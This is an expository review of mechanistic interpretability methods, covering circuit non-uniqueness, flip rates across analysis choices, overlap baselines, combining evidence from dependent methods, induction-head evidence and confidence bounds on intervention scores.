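Exact patching showed that attribution patching had underestimated the effect of one head in GPT-2 small. A mistake is harder to notice when both measurements are exact. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, while it answered two-option questions about capital cities. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons also mattered on new questions. But replacing their values with those from other capital questions hardly changed the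 lead.

The two results are compatible because the neurons' activations are nearly constant. Their typical size is 2.53, and they typically differ from their average on other questions by only 0.12. As with the head that adds about 5 units on every input, the damage from zeroing them is not evidence that they carry anything specific to the question, such as the fact that Paris is the capital of France. Swapping in values from other questions revealed this, which a comparison with random neurons could not have done.

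### Several sets of parts that each suffice

In a second experiment, Yavuz used two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower. Copying the activations of 12 selected neurons from the simpler question of which country contains the tower often made the model answer "France" instead of "Paris". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. For some questions, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This was true for 3 of the 10 questions whose answer the whole group changed in a Qwen model, 7 of 10 in a Llama model and 7 of 8 in a Gemma model.

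This is weak evidence for several mechanisms, since a subset may be able to change an answer without being able to compute it. When the right answer is only slightly ahead, many different interventions may be enough to overturn it. Separate subsets were more common when the lead was small (13 of 15 cases) than when it was large (4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results.

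Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits that can each do a whole task. They found one circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections and share 96, a Jaccard overlap of 4.1 per cent (96/2,351). Each circuit gets every test sentence right when all other connections are set to zero.

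Either circuit is therefore sufficient, but that does not make them independent. Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's connections and the rest of the network in place, yet accuracy falls to 46 per cent, about chance. A fully independent second mechanism should have kept working. Either the 96 shared connections are essential, or the rest of the network interferes with what remains of the second circuit.

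### One name for two tasks

Chen and colleagues also found 11 connections that all their circuits share. These 11 alone were enough for an accuracy above 90 per cent, and three of them alone reached 86.7 per cent. The three form a path from the token vectors through the first MLP and one late attention head to the output. When they removed these three connections from the circuits, average accuracy fell to 52.3 per cent, so the three seemed indispensable.

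However, the task combines two sentence patterns. The name to predict comes first in "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and second if the sentence begins with "John and Mary". When Chen and colleagues searched each pattern separately, they found small circuits that performed well without any of the three connections. The core is hard to avoid only if one circuit has to handle both patterns.

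A circuit that succeeds alone may not work the way the full network does. The late head in this core is one of the two that Wang and colleagues found to lower the right name's score. In the three-connection circuit, the head receives no input that could direct its attention, so it may suppress every name in the sentence, the repeated name most of all. That would leave the right name ahead. If so, the circuit reaches the right answer by a method that the full network does not depend on.

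### Overlap needs a baseline

A Jaccard overlap of 4 per cent can be well above chance, depending on the size of the circuits. GPT-2 small has 32,491 possible connections when researchers count the inputs to each head's queries, keys and values separately. If two circuits each consist of $k$ connections chosen at random from $E$ possible connections, their overlap will be about $k/(2E-k)$, which is 0.3 per cent for circuits of 200 connections in GPT-2 small.

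Another useful baseline is how much a method's results overlap when it is run again on a fresh sample of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, show that small changes to the prompts or settings can produce very different circuits. Even when measured exactly, one connection's effect varies widely from input to input. If two methods have an overlap of 0.30 with each other, and each has an overlap of only 0.35 between its own runs, there is little disagreement between the methods left to explain.

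High overlap does not prove accuracy either. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a method would have perfect overlap if it returned the same circuit for every task. The paper's proposed method produced more consistent circuits than an established one, but they were not always more faithful.

### How often the conclusion changes

Two circuits with little overlap might still support the same conclusion. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, August 2026), a preregistered study, measured how often they do. The study was motivated by the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. A circuit is poor documentation if another competent analyst would have reported something different.

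Mahale studied indirect object identification in GPT-2 small and varied seven choices: the method of scoring connections, the type of ablation, the corrupted prompts, the measure of circuit performance, the threshold that determines circuit size, the wording of the prompts, and the random sample of prompts. All the options came from published implementations. One scoring method failed to run, which left 15,840 combinations. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of these, so 7,561 produced a result.

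A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short claim about where it mostly lies (early, middle or late layers) and how large it is (sparse, moderate or distributed). The flip rate is the probability that two combinations chosen at random give different claims. If $n_c$ of $N$ combinations give claim $c$, it is

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

Suppose ten analysts study the same model, and six locate a behaviour in early layers, three in late layers and one in the middle. Then $F = 1 - (30 + 6 + 0)/90 = 0.6$. Counting pairs gives the same answer, because 27 of the 45 pairs of analysts disagree.

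In Mahale's study, the median pair of circuits shared 4 per cent of their connections, and 73.2 per cent of pairs led to different claims. With nine possible claims, at most about 89 per cent of pairs could differ. The two most common claims contradict each other about both location and size. A distributed circuit in early layers came from 41.1 per cent of the combinations, and a sparse circuit in late layers came from 28.5 per cent.

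Agreeing on one setting in advance would help only a little. To measure the effect, Mahale counted only pairs that share a value for that setting:

| What the pairs have in common | Pairs with different claims |
|---|---|
| Nothing required | 73.2% |
| Performance measure | 59.4% |
| Type of ablation | 70.1% |
| Sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| Circuit size | 27.5% |

The performance measure made the most difference of the seven choices. Nearly all combinations produced a circuit under one measure, while 78 per cent produced none under another. As a result, 52 per cent of the combinations that produced a circuit use the same measure, although the design gave each of the four measures an equal share. The overall flip rate therefore describes this mixture of settings and could be different for another.

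Circuit size accounts for much of the disagreement, but it results from the analysis and is not one of the seven choices. Among pairs of circuits with the same number of connections, 27.1 per cent still differ even when the claim names only the layers.

### The comparison with random circuits

Large random circuits agree with each other only because the claims are too coarse to distinguish them. A random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches all 156 heads and MLPs, so it always gives the same claim. This makes Mahale's circuits look less stable than random circuits of the same size, which had a flip rate of 67.7 per cent.

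The fairer comparison is between circuits of the same size. On average, 27.5 per cent of pairs of discovered circuits then give different claims, compared with 42.3 per cent of random pairs. The results for individual sizes show what lies behind these averages:

| Connections in each circuit | Discovered circuits that differ | Random circuits that differ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 73% |
| 200 | 51% | 64% |
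| 1,000 | 51% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% |

Discovered circuits also become indistinguishable from one another once they are large enough, which lowers their average flip rate. For circuits of up to 200 connections, where the claims can be used to distinguish circuits within each kind, the flip rates are about 45 per cent for discovered circuits and 73 per cent for random ones. The methods therefore find something real about the model, but two analysts with circuits of the same small size would still disagree almost half the time.

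### Different circuits for the same computation

Two months earlier, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) had argued in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that circuits can look different and still do the same thing. In their copying task, the model sees five random words followed by a target word, then ten other words, then the first five again, and has to produce the target. They drew the words from four frequency bands, ranging from rare to common, and added a mixed set. The same rule solves the task whether the words are rare or common.

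One study extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Its main method removes connections one at a time if the output hardly changes without them. In the largest model, circuits from separate samples of the same word-frequency band had an overlap of only 0.385. Circuits from different bands had an average overlap of 0.366, which is only slightly lower, so the low overlap between bands may not mean that the model handles rare and common words differently.

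Makou and colleagues then tested whether connections found for only one band help mainly with that band. They added the connections specific to one band to those common to all five sets of words. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81 to 97 per cent of the gain on the band itself. The connections that appeared in at least three of the five sets recovered almost all of the full circuits' accuracy in every model except the smallest.

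They kept only the selected connections, whereas many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit and so include much more of the network. In the largest model, that looser test would have raised the accuracy of the connections common to all five sets by 85 percentage points.

To check that their method could detect differences, Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt tells the model either to copy a word from the prompt or to answer from a memorised table. Ablating attention heads in later layers impaired copying but not recall from the table, while ablating the MLPs there did the reverse. In the six models that showed this double dissociation, circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on the same rule. Connections specific to one rule did not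 help with the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in small networks where the separation is sharp.

Makou and colleagues also swapped the residual stream at the last position between prompts from different bands. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the swapped state at least 94 per cent of the time. The best results came from late layers, where the stream may already contain the answer. The swaps therefore show that these models represent answers from different bands in a common form, but are weaker evidence that the models compute those answers the same way.

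### Where the two studies conflict

Both studies found circuits with little in common. Makou and colleagues conclude that a search returns one of many interchangeable circuits for the same computation. Mahale considers this explanation and rejects it, on the grounds that interchangeable circuits should get the same examples right. Two circuits in Mahale's study agreed on whether an example was right or wrong in 60.3 per cent of cases, which is barely more than chance. Cohen's kappa expresses this on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement:

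$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected from two circuits with the same accuracies but unrelated errors. Mahale's value is 0.015.

Comparing the circuits' errors gives only limited evidence about their mechanisms. Average accuracy in the study ranges from 51 to 95 per cent, depending on circuit size. If a circuit only has to prefer one of two names, 51 per cent is close to guessing, and the errors of two guessing circuits reveal little about how they work. At 95 per cent, two circuits with independent errors would agree on 90.5 per cent of examples ($0.95^2 + 0.05^2$). Their few errors could fall on different examples even if the circuits share a main mechanism and differ only in minor connections.

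The corresponding figure from Makou and colleagues has the same weakness. Their circuits agreed on 78 to 93 per cent of examples in the four larger models. Average accuracies in those models were 88 to 96 per cent, so circuits with unrelated errors would agree on about 79 to 92 per cent. The evidence for a single mechanism is therefore the shared connections and the transfer between bands, which Mahale did not test.

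The studies also varied different things. Makou and colleagues changed the words and mostly kept the method fixed, using a task chosen because it requires only one rule. Mahale changed the method on a fixed task, which may combine two rules, according to Chen and colleagues. Both conclusions could be right for the circuits they describe.

To find out whether the circuits share one mechanism or use several, one could take those from Mahale's settings that pass a common accuracy threshold and test them as Makou and colleagues did. If they share a mechanism, the connections found under most settings should recover nearly all the accuracy, and those found under only one setting should add little specific to that setting. If there are several mechanisms, the circuits should fall into groups with different cores, as they did for copying and the memorised table. It would also help to compare the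 circuits' margins between the right and the wrong name, which contain more information than a count of errors. Mahale had preregistered a replication on Pythia-160m, one of the models Makou and colleagues used, but another flip rate would not show whether the circuits share a core.

Even if there is only one mechanism, the high flip rate would still be a problem for anyone relying on a single search. One researcher might locate the mechanism in early layers and another in late layers, each mistaking part of a larger set of possible circuits for the whole set.

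### Two algorithms in one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests are enough to single out one explanation, a property they call identifiability. In a large model, a better search might always find the one true circuit, so they studied networks small enough to check every possible circuit.

Méloux and colleagues studied a network that had learned XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They ran every possible part of it separately and found 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly. The network had only 18 connections, so these circuits must overlap heavily, and some may differ only in a connection that hardly matters.

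The result for algorithms is more troubling. XOR can combine "A or B" with "not both", or it can combine "B but not A" with "A but not B":

| A, B | A or B | Not both | B but not A | A but not B | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first algorithm outputs 1 if both of its intermediate values are 1, and the second outputs 1 if either of its intermediate values is 1. To test whether the network uses an algorithm, researchers assign each intermediate value to certain neurons and swap those neurons' activations between two inputs. For example, if the input is (0, 1) and the activations of the "not both" neurons are replaced with those from (1, 1), the output should change from 1 to 0 under the first algorithm. An assignment passes if the network's output matches the algorithm's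 after every such swap.

Méloux and colleagues found 159 assignments that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm. The network's outputs and its responses to these interventions therefore do not determine which algorithm it uses, or where in the network it runs. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of valid assignments from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once lowered the number, perhaps because this left less spare capacity.

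Two explanations can differ without conflicting. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the same circuit has different valid descriptions at different levels of detail. The two XOR algorithms do conflict, because both describe the network at the level of logic gates but with different intermediate steps.

It is uncertain how far this applies to language models, which must fit many more tasks into their weights. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should explain why. They still found 3,209 valid circuits in the final layers of a somewhat larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

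### Is one explanation necessary?

Méloux and colleagues discuss two responses. One is that an explanation should be unique if it is to give real understanding. Someone who knows only that a network computes XOR in one of two incompatible ways does not know how it works. On this view, the tests need to be stricter, for example by requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network, including why the parts it leaves out do not matter. Choosing the smallest circuit is not enough, because several can be equally small, and one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a different explanation.

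The other response is that an explanation is good enough if it predicts what the network will do and lets people control it. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient.

The comparison with physics holds only if the rival explanations agree on everything that matters. Two circuits can behave the same on the sentences used to find them but differently on a new sentence pattern. Controlling a model can also require knowing more than one valid explanation. A single mechanism may be enough to make a model answer in French, but removing the ability requires disabling every mechanism that can produce it.

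## Combining evidence about one module

When two methods select the same part of a network, their agreement counts as evidence only to the extent that their errors are independent. If the same flaw causes errors in both, the second result adds no further evidence.

Suppose that 100 of a network's 1,000 heads belong to a module, so the prior probability for any head is 0.1. A test passes 80 per cent of the members and, wrongly, 20 per cent of the other heads. So 80 members and 180 other heads pass, and a head that passes is a member with probability 80/260, or 0.31. A second test has the same error rates. If its errors are unrelated to those of the first, 64 members and 36 other heads pass both tests, and the probability rises to 0.64. If the two tests always err together, the same 260 heads pass both and the probability stays at 0.31.

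Most pairs of methods fall somewhere in between. In general,

$$\frac{P(\text{member}\mid\text{both pass})}{P(\text{other}\mid\text{both pass})} = \frac{0.1}{0.9}\times\frac{P(\text{both pass}\mid\text{member})}{P(\text{both pass}\mid\text{other})}.$$

If the second test repeats the first test's result half the time and is independent otherwise, a member passes both with probability 0.72 and any other head with probability 0.12, a ratio of 6. The probability that a head passing both tests is a member is then 0.40, so this partial dependence removes nearly three quarters of the increase in probability that an independent second test would have provided.

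Shared false alarms do the most harm. If both tests wrongly pass the same 180 heads but miss members independently, 64 members pass both tests along with those 180 heads. A head that passes both then has a 0.26 probability of being a member, lower than after one test.

### Which methods fail separately

Mechanistic Validity's *Evidence Families*, part of an online guide to standards for interpretability claims, groups methods by the kind of signal they measure. Two methods that intervene on activations share weaknesses. For example, both can miss a component's effect when backup components compensate for its removal. Reading the weights avoids this problem because it doesn't involve running the network, but it may pick out structure that the network never uses, which an intervention would expose. Agreement between reading the weights and intervening on activations is therefore stronger evidence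 than agreement between mean and resample ablation, which the same guide's *Verdict Tier 4* treats as closer to repeating one experiment.

Agreement between methods can also be circular. If researchers find a circuit with activation patching and then use path patching only on the heads in that circuit, the second result is unlikely to contradict the first.

However, weight-level and activation-level methods are not necessarily independent. Weight patching also runs the network, so backup components can affect its scores too. Both kinds of method usually use the same prompts and units. If a function lies in a subspace that isn't aligned with individual neurons, and both methods rank single neurons, both may rank the same few neurons with large activations highest.

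Even a minor convention, such as how to break ties, can make two circuits appear to agree. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of simple logical proofs, then compared circuits from an ordinary model and a weight-sparse one. The two models' top ten attention heads overlapped strongly when a fixed rule broke ties between heads with equal scores, but the overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke ties at random. Groups of connections overlapped little to begin with, sometimes hardly more than a random baseline.

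Researchers can directly measure how much two tests' errors depend on each other in networks whose mechanism they know, such as transformers compiled from simple programs. With the error rates above, both tests would pass 4 per cent of the parts outside the mechanism if their errors were independent, and 20 per cent if their errors always coincided. The figure could be quite different for a trained language model, because it has redundancy that compiled networks mostly lack.

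*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) distinguishes whether methods converge from whether any of them finds the true factors, and suggests that the first question is easier to answer. Several methods could converge on the same wrong answer.

### A matrix of traits and methods

Psychologists have the same problem with personality tests. Two questionnaires on anxiety may give similar scores because both measure anxiety, or because some people tick "yes" to almost anything. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring several traits with several methods and comparing all the results at once. In an example from Lancaster University's *Multitrait-multimethod matrix*, the methods are ratings by parents, peers and teachers.

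For networks, modules take the place of traits, and the overlap between two sets of parts takes the place of a correlation. Suppose that researchers look for a French module (F) and an arithmetic module (A) with weight patching (1), activation patching (2) and ablation (3). The invented Jaccard overlaps are:

| | F1 | A1 | F2 | A2 | F3 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | (0.60) | | | | | |
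| A1 | 0.10 | (0.58) | | | | |
| F2 | 0.35 | 0.04 | (0.55) | | | |
| A2 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.30 | (0.57) | | |
| F3 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.08 | (0.50) | |
| A3 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.12 | (0.52) |

The figures in brackets give the agreement between two runs of one method on fresh samples of prompts, which limits how much agreement to expect in other comparisons. Méloux and colleagues recommend routinely resampling this way in circuit research.

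Results from different methods overlap by 0.31 to 0.40 when the target is the same module and by at most 0.09 when the targets are different modules, so the agreement is specific to the module. The hardest test is to compare the same-module overlaps with those from one method applied to different modules, because the method's biases can raise the latter. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), which applies the matrix to ergonomics, lists this comparison among Campbell and Fiske's criteria. Here the single-method overlaps are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.12, all below 0.31, so the invented modules pass.

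Activation patching only narrowly passes. Its result of 0.30 could mean that French and arithmetic share some components, or that the method tends to select highly active components whatever the task. Ablating the shared components and testing a third, unrelated ability would help distinguish these explanations.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports results for six tasks and five language models and compares two variants of attribution patching. The first averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts, and the second replaces the gradient with a rule that keeps total importance the same from layer to layer.

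| | Heads and MLP blocks | Single MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap: same task, two methods | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Overlap: two tasks, first method | 0.56 | Near 0 for almost all pairs |
| Specificity gap, first method | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, second method | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when researchers ablate its own circuit, minus the average accuracy it loses when they ablate the other tasks' circuits.

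For heads and MLP blocks, these circuits fail Campbell and Fiske's hardest comparison by a wide margin. A circuit's contents depend more on the method that produced it than on the task. In the two Gemma models, MLP blocks make up 93.5 and 98.5 per cent of the circuits from the first method. The smallest model has 234 components, 26 of them MLP blocks, and each example's circuit contains about 23 components. Two random choices of 23 blocks from 26 would overlap by about 0.79. A researcher who saw only the overlap of 0.56 might conclude that addition and school science questions share a mechanism.

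Neurons pass the comparison, but their repeatability is poor. Under the first method, the neurons that recur in at least half of a task's examples make up only 3.9 per cent of a typical example's circuit, compared with 88.6 per cent for heads and MLP blocks. So far, these methods can produce stable sets or specific sets, but not sets that are both. Sparse autoencoder features, tested in one model, behaved much like neurons.

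### Agreement across languages

Researchers can also hold the method fixed and look for agreement across inputs. Long (2025) proposes such a rule for multilingual models in *Triangulation as an Acceptance Rule for Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability*. Under this rule, a circuit must be necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, and both effects must remain stable when the wording changes but the meaning does not.

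Long's worked example is translation into French, where words often have to mark a person's gender. The score measures how strongly the model favours an inclusive form over a masculine or feminine one at the first word that commits it. The same sentence in English, German and Spanish forms a "reference family", because the meaning is constant and the language varies. Changing "he" to "she" changes the meaning, so it produces a sentence outside the family. The rule combines four kinds of intervention:

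| Intervention | Required result |
|---|---|
| Remove the circuit | The score falls by at least a set amount |
| Copy its activations from a sentence with a different gender requirement | The score moves in the predicted direction by at least a set amount |
| Copy its activations from the same sentence in another language | The score hardly changes |
| Copy the activations of parts that only track language or script | The score hardly changes |

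Languages split sentences into different tokens and may represent them differently, so a learned map first translates the activations from one language to the other. Long limits how far this step can move the activations, to keep them close to states the model actually produces. Each language may also have its own version of the circuit.

The triangulation score $T$ is the share of sampled interventions that give the required result. Long accepts a mechanism if $T$ reaches a threshold $\eta$ overall and for every language $e$ separately:

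$$T \ge \eta \quad\text{and}\quad \min_e T(e) \ge \eta.$$

If 170 of 200 interventions succeed, $T$ is 0.85, with a 95 per cent interval of about 0.79 to 0.89. The correct interval is wider if many interventions reuse the same sentences. Long would choose $\eta$ by running the procedure on placebo circuits, such as random ones, and setting the threshold so that few pass.

Averaging over the four kinds of intervention can hide failures on individual kinds. If each makes up a quarter of the sample, a circuit that does nothing can score 0.5, because it passes every test that requires no change. A circuit that fails only the test for language cues can score 0.75. Placebos should raise the threshold above 0.5, but a separate minimum for each kind of test would be safer.

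Long has specified the experiments but reports no results. The plan covers four families of models, three sets of translations or rewritten sentences, and a comparison with four existing tests. It is therefore unknown whether the rule rejects more false circuits than those tests without also rejecting true ones. All the planned interventions act on activations, so a flaw that activation patching has in every language could let a circuit pass in all of them. Long acknowledges that several redundant circuits could also pass.

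### Induction heads

The research on induction heads shows how different kinds of evidence add up in practice. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that these heads, which continue repeated patterns, account for most in-context learning in transformers of every size. By in-context learning they meant that a model predicts later tokens better than earlier ones, which they measured as the difference in prediction error between the 50th and 500th tokens. (The term often refers instead to learning a task from a few examples in the prompt.)

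They studied 34 models, with up to 13 billion parameters, and gave six arguments:

1. In-context learning and induction heads appear in the same short stretch of training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. The difference in error rises from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and then stays there. One-layer models develop neither.
2. A change to the architecture that makes induction heads easier to form also brings in-context learning forward.
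3. In small models, removing the heads removes much of the in-context learning.
4. Some heads in large models that copy random sequences also match words across languages or follow abstract patterns.
5. In small models without MLPs, the weights show how the heads work.
6. Small and large models look alike on all these measurements, which suggests that they use the same mechanism.

Olsson and colleagues graded each argument. These are their grades for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning:

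| Evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Changed architecture | Medium | Medium | Weak |
| Ablation | Strong | Medium | None |
| Abstract examples | None | None | Plausibility only |
| Weights | Weak | None | None |
| Similarity across sizes | None | None | Analogy only |
| Overall | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

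They graded the weights much higher, as strong evidence in small models, for the modest claim that the heads contribute *something*.

The timing evidence has an obvious rival explanation. Induction heads need one layer to use another's output, and models may learn to combine layers at about this time. That new skill could produce induction heads and, separately, other mechanisms for in-context learning. The second argument helps here. Olsson and colleagues let each head mix the key $k_j$ at position $j$ with the key at the position before it,

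$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1},$$

where $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a learned number between 0 and 1. A single layer can then match a token's predecessor with no help from an earlier layer. As the hypothesis predicted, one-layer models now developed in-context learning, although they had no layers to combine.

For small attention-only models, the evidence therefore comes from methods with different weaknesses. Backup heads could distort the ablations but not the reading of the weights, and the ablations test whether the model uses what the weights contain. Most of this evidence is missing for large models. The sixth argument is inferred from the other five, so it does little to guard against their errors. Olsson and colleagues also had only about 15 snapshots of each large model's training.

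Later work has filled part of the gap. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports ablating all the induction heads in models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. On artificial token sequences, the two smaller models fell to chance and the largest did much worse, while ablating equal numbers of other heads had little effect. This is controlled causal evidence from models with MLPs. But because the task was artificial, the result doesn't show how much in-context learning on ordinary text depends on these heads. The largest model's remaining ability also suggests that something else contributes.

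*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that induction heads emerge later when contexts are longer. Experimenters could vary context length to change when the heads emerge, without changing the architecture, and check whether the onset of in-context learning shifts too.

### Stating the assumptions

Combining two results requires knowing the assumptions behind each. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers rarely state these assumptions in interpretability papers. They distinguish validation, which measures what happened after an intervention, from identification, which explains why that outcome supports one particular mechanism. For example, a circuit may reproduce 90 per cent of a model's performance without being the mechanism the model normally uses.

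Lin and Liu list three assumptions behind a typical claim from activation patching: the circuit includes all the relevant pathways, patching does not activate a dormant pathway, and the score measures the behaviour of interest. They cite an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which patching a feature's supposed direction changed the behaviour as expected. Activating another direction at right angles to it also did so, so the effect alone could not show which direction mattered.

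None of the ten well-known papers they audited had a section devoted to such assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five papers treated a validation score as support for a causal claim without distinguishing the score from the claim, and three did so in part. The two that made the distinction were both critiques of existing methods.

A larger audit covers 30 papers, but the evidence it provides is limited. Two people coded the papers from titles, abstracts and basic details. They found no section on assumptions in any of them, but an abstract usually wouldn't show whether the main text has one. Between 19 and 26 papers used validation in place of identification, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. The coders agreed only modestly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (Cohen's kappa of 0.26).

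Lin and Liu ask authors to state whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it and give a numbered list of its assumptions. For each core assumption, authors should provide a test, an analysis of what happens if it fails, or a description of what would count against it. They should also explain how their conclusions would change if key assumptions failed. One objection is that sections listing assumptions would become boilerplate, but Lin and Liu accept that risk and want reviewers to look for real tests.

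The lists of assumptions would help combine evidence even if authors wrote them carelessly. If two methods both assume that patching activates no dormant pathway, their agreement can't support that assumption. A third method that doesn't rely on it would add more evidence than another variant of patching.

### Error bounds on intervention scores

Even a sound experiment gives an uncertain score, because it uses a limited sample of prompts and interventions. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats every such score as an estimate of an average,

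$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{(X,I)\sim \mathcal D\times\Pi}\,[\,Y(X,I)\,],$$

where $Y$ is a score between 0 and 1, $\mathcal D$ is the stated population of inputs $X$, and $\Pi$ is the stated population of interventions $I$. With $n$ random trials fixed in advance, a standard bound puts the estimate within

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true average with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 2,000 trials and 95 per cent confidence, $\varepsilon$ is 0.030.

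But researchers rarely fix the number of trials in advance. They check the results as they come in and stop when the answer seems clear, which makes them more likely to be misled by chance. Asiaee's simplest remedy replaces $\delta$ with $6\delta/(\pi^2n^2)$, so that the bound holds at every sample size at once. This widens the margin at 2,000 trials to 0.070. A second method, which accounts for how much the scores vary, narrowed the margin to about 0.005 for circuits in GPT-2 small.

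Those circuits, meant to explain indirect object identification, contained between 3 and 13 attention heads. Restoring them in a corrupted run recovered, on average, 0.959 to 0.972 of the intact model's performance. With the narrower margin, 102 trials were enough to establish that the 13-head circuit recovers at least 0.90 of that performance, and 110 were enough for three Name Mover Heads alone. With the wider margin, it took 1,875 trials to establish this for the 13-head circuit, and 2,000 were not enough for the three heads.

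The bound does not settle how to interpret the score. Restoring favours the late parts of a circuit, so we would expect a recovery of 0.96 whether the three heads perform the whole task or only its last step. Asiaee states that the method addresses estimation and leaves identification open.

The score also depends on which interventions the researcher samples. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, Asiaee kept 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer and tested whether this reduced network responded to interventions as the original did. Each intervention swapped some of the kept neurons' activations between two images. The best reduced network matched the original 99.0 per cent of the time when each neuron had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, but only 68.9 per cent when the chance was 50 per cent. Describing a reduced network as "faithful" is therefore incomplete without specifying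 the population of interventions used to test it.

Searching over many parts requires an even stricter standard. If none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had an effect and each test had a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, about seven heads would seem to matter. Asiaee's simplest correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of heads.

More trials reduce sampling error, and using fresh prompts for each method keeps that error independent between methods. Errors that two methods share because of how they are designed remain at any sample size.

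### Whether all methods must agree

One could require every method to select the same parts, a rule that is easy to apply and hard to manipulate. Mechanistic Validity treats an overlap above 0.6 between independent methods as strong support, and an overlap below 0.3 as a warning that the circuit found depends on the method used.

However, the rule would reject some real modules, such as one that stores an ability in early parts and routes it through middle ones. The methods may also test different things. Millière and Buckner's *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* gives three conditions for saying that an activation pattern represents a feature. The pattern must carry information about the feature, the model must use that information, and the model must be able to represent the feature wrongly. Probes test only the first condition, so there is no reason to expect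 them to select the same patterns as an intervention that tests the second.

Researchers could excuse every mismatch between the evidence and a proposed module. They could explain a failed weight test by calling the module a router, an ablation that doesn't impair the task by saying a backup took over, and damage to other tasks by calling the module general-purpose. Each explanation is sometimes true, but if researchers would accept one whatever the results were, the results can't support their claim about the module.

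The arithmetic from the start of the section shows what is at stake. Suppose that a head passes activation patching and fails weight patching. If both tests pass 80 per cent of members and 20 per cent of other heads, the failure cancels the pass and the probability returns to 0.10. But suppose that the claim concerns a router whose weights training left alone, and that weight patching misses 95 per cent of such heads. The failure is then slightly more likely for a true router than for an unrelated head, which fails 80 per cent of the time. The probability becomes

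$$\frac{0.1\times0.8\times0.95}{0.1\times0.8\times0.95 + 0.9\times0.2\times0.8} = 0.35.$$

The same two results either increase support for the claim or leave it unchanged, depending on the role researchers assign to the head. If they can assign the role after seeing the results, they can always choose the one that gives the higher figure.

Researchers can address both worries by predicting in advance which methods should differ and how. For the French module, they might predict that weight patching will select early neurons, that activation patching will select middle heads, and that the two lists will hardly overlap. They might also predict that path patching will show most of the effect passing from the neurons to the heads, and that ablating either group will impair French much more than arithmetic. Mechanistic Validity requires the measure, the threshold and the data to be fixed beforehand,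 so researchers would need to replace "most" and "much more" with numbers.

Such a prediction would fail if, for example, weight patching selected the middle heads or the early neurons had no effect on them. If the whole pattern would appear 60 per cent of the time when the account is correct and 10 per cent of the time when it is wrong, seeing it raises the account's probability from 0.1 to 0.4. If researchers would have accepted any pattern as support, the probability stays at 0.1.

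Researchers often can't make a useful prediction until they have explored the network. They can explore with one set of tasks and test the prediction on another. For example, to test Sun and colleagues' account of sources in early layers and routers in middle layers, researchers could choose an instruction that isn't among the six in that study. Before running the experiments, they would write down which layers and kinds of component each method should select.

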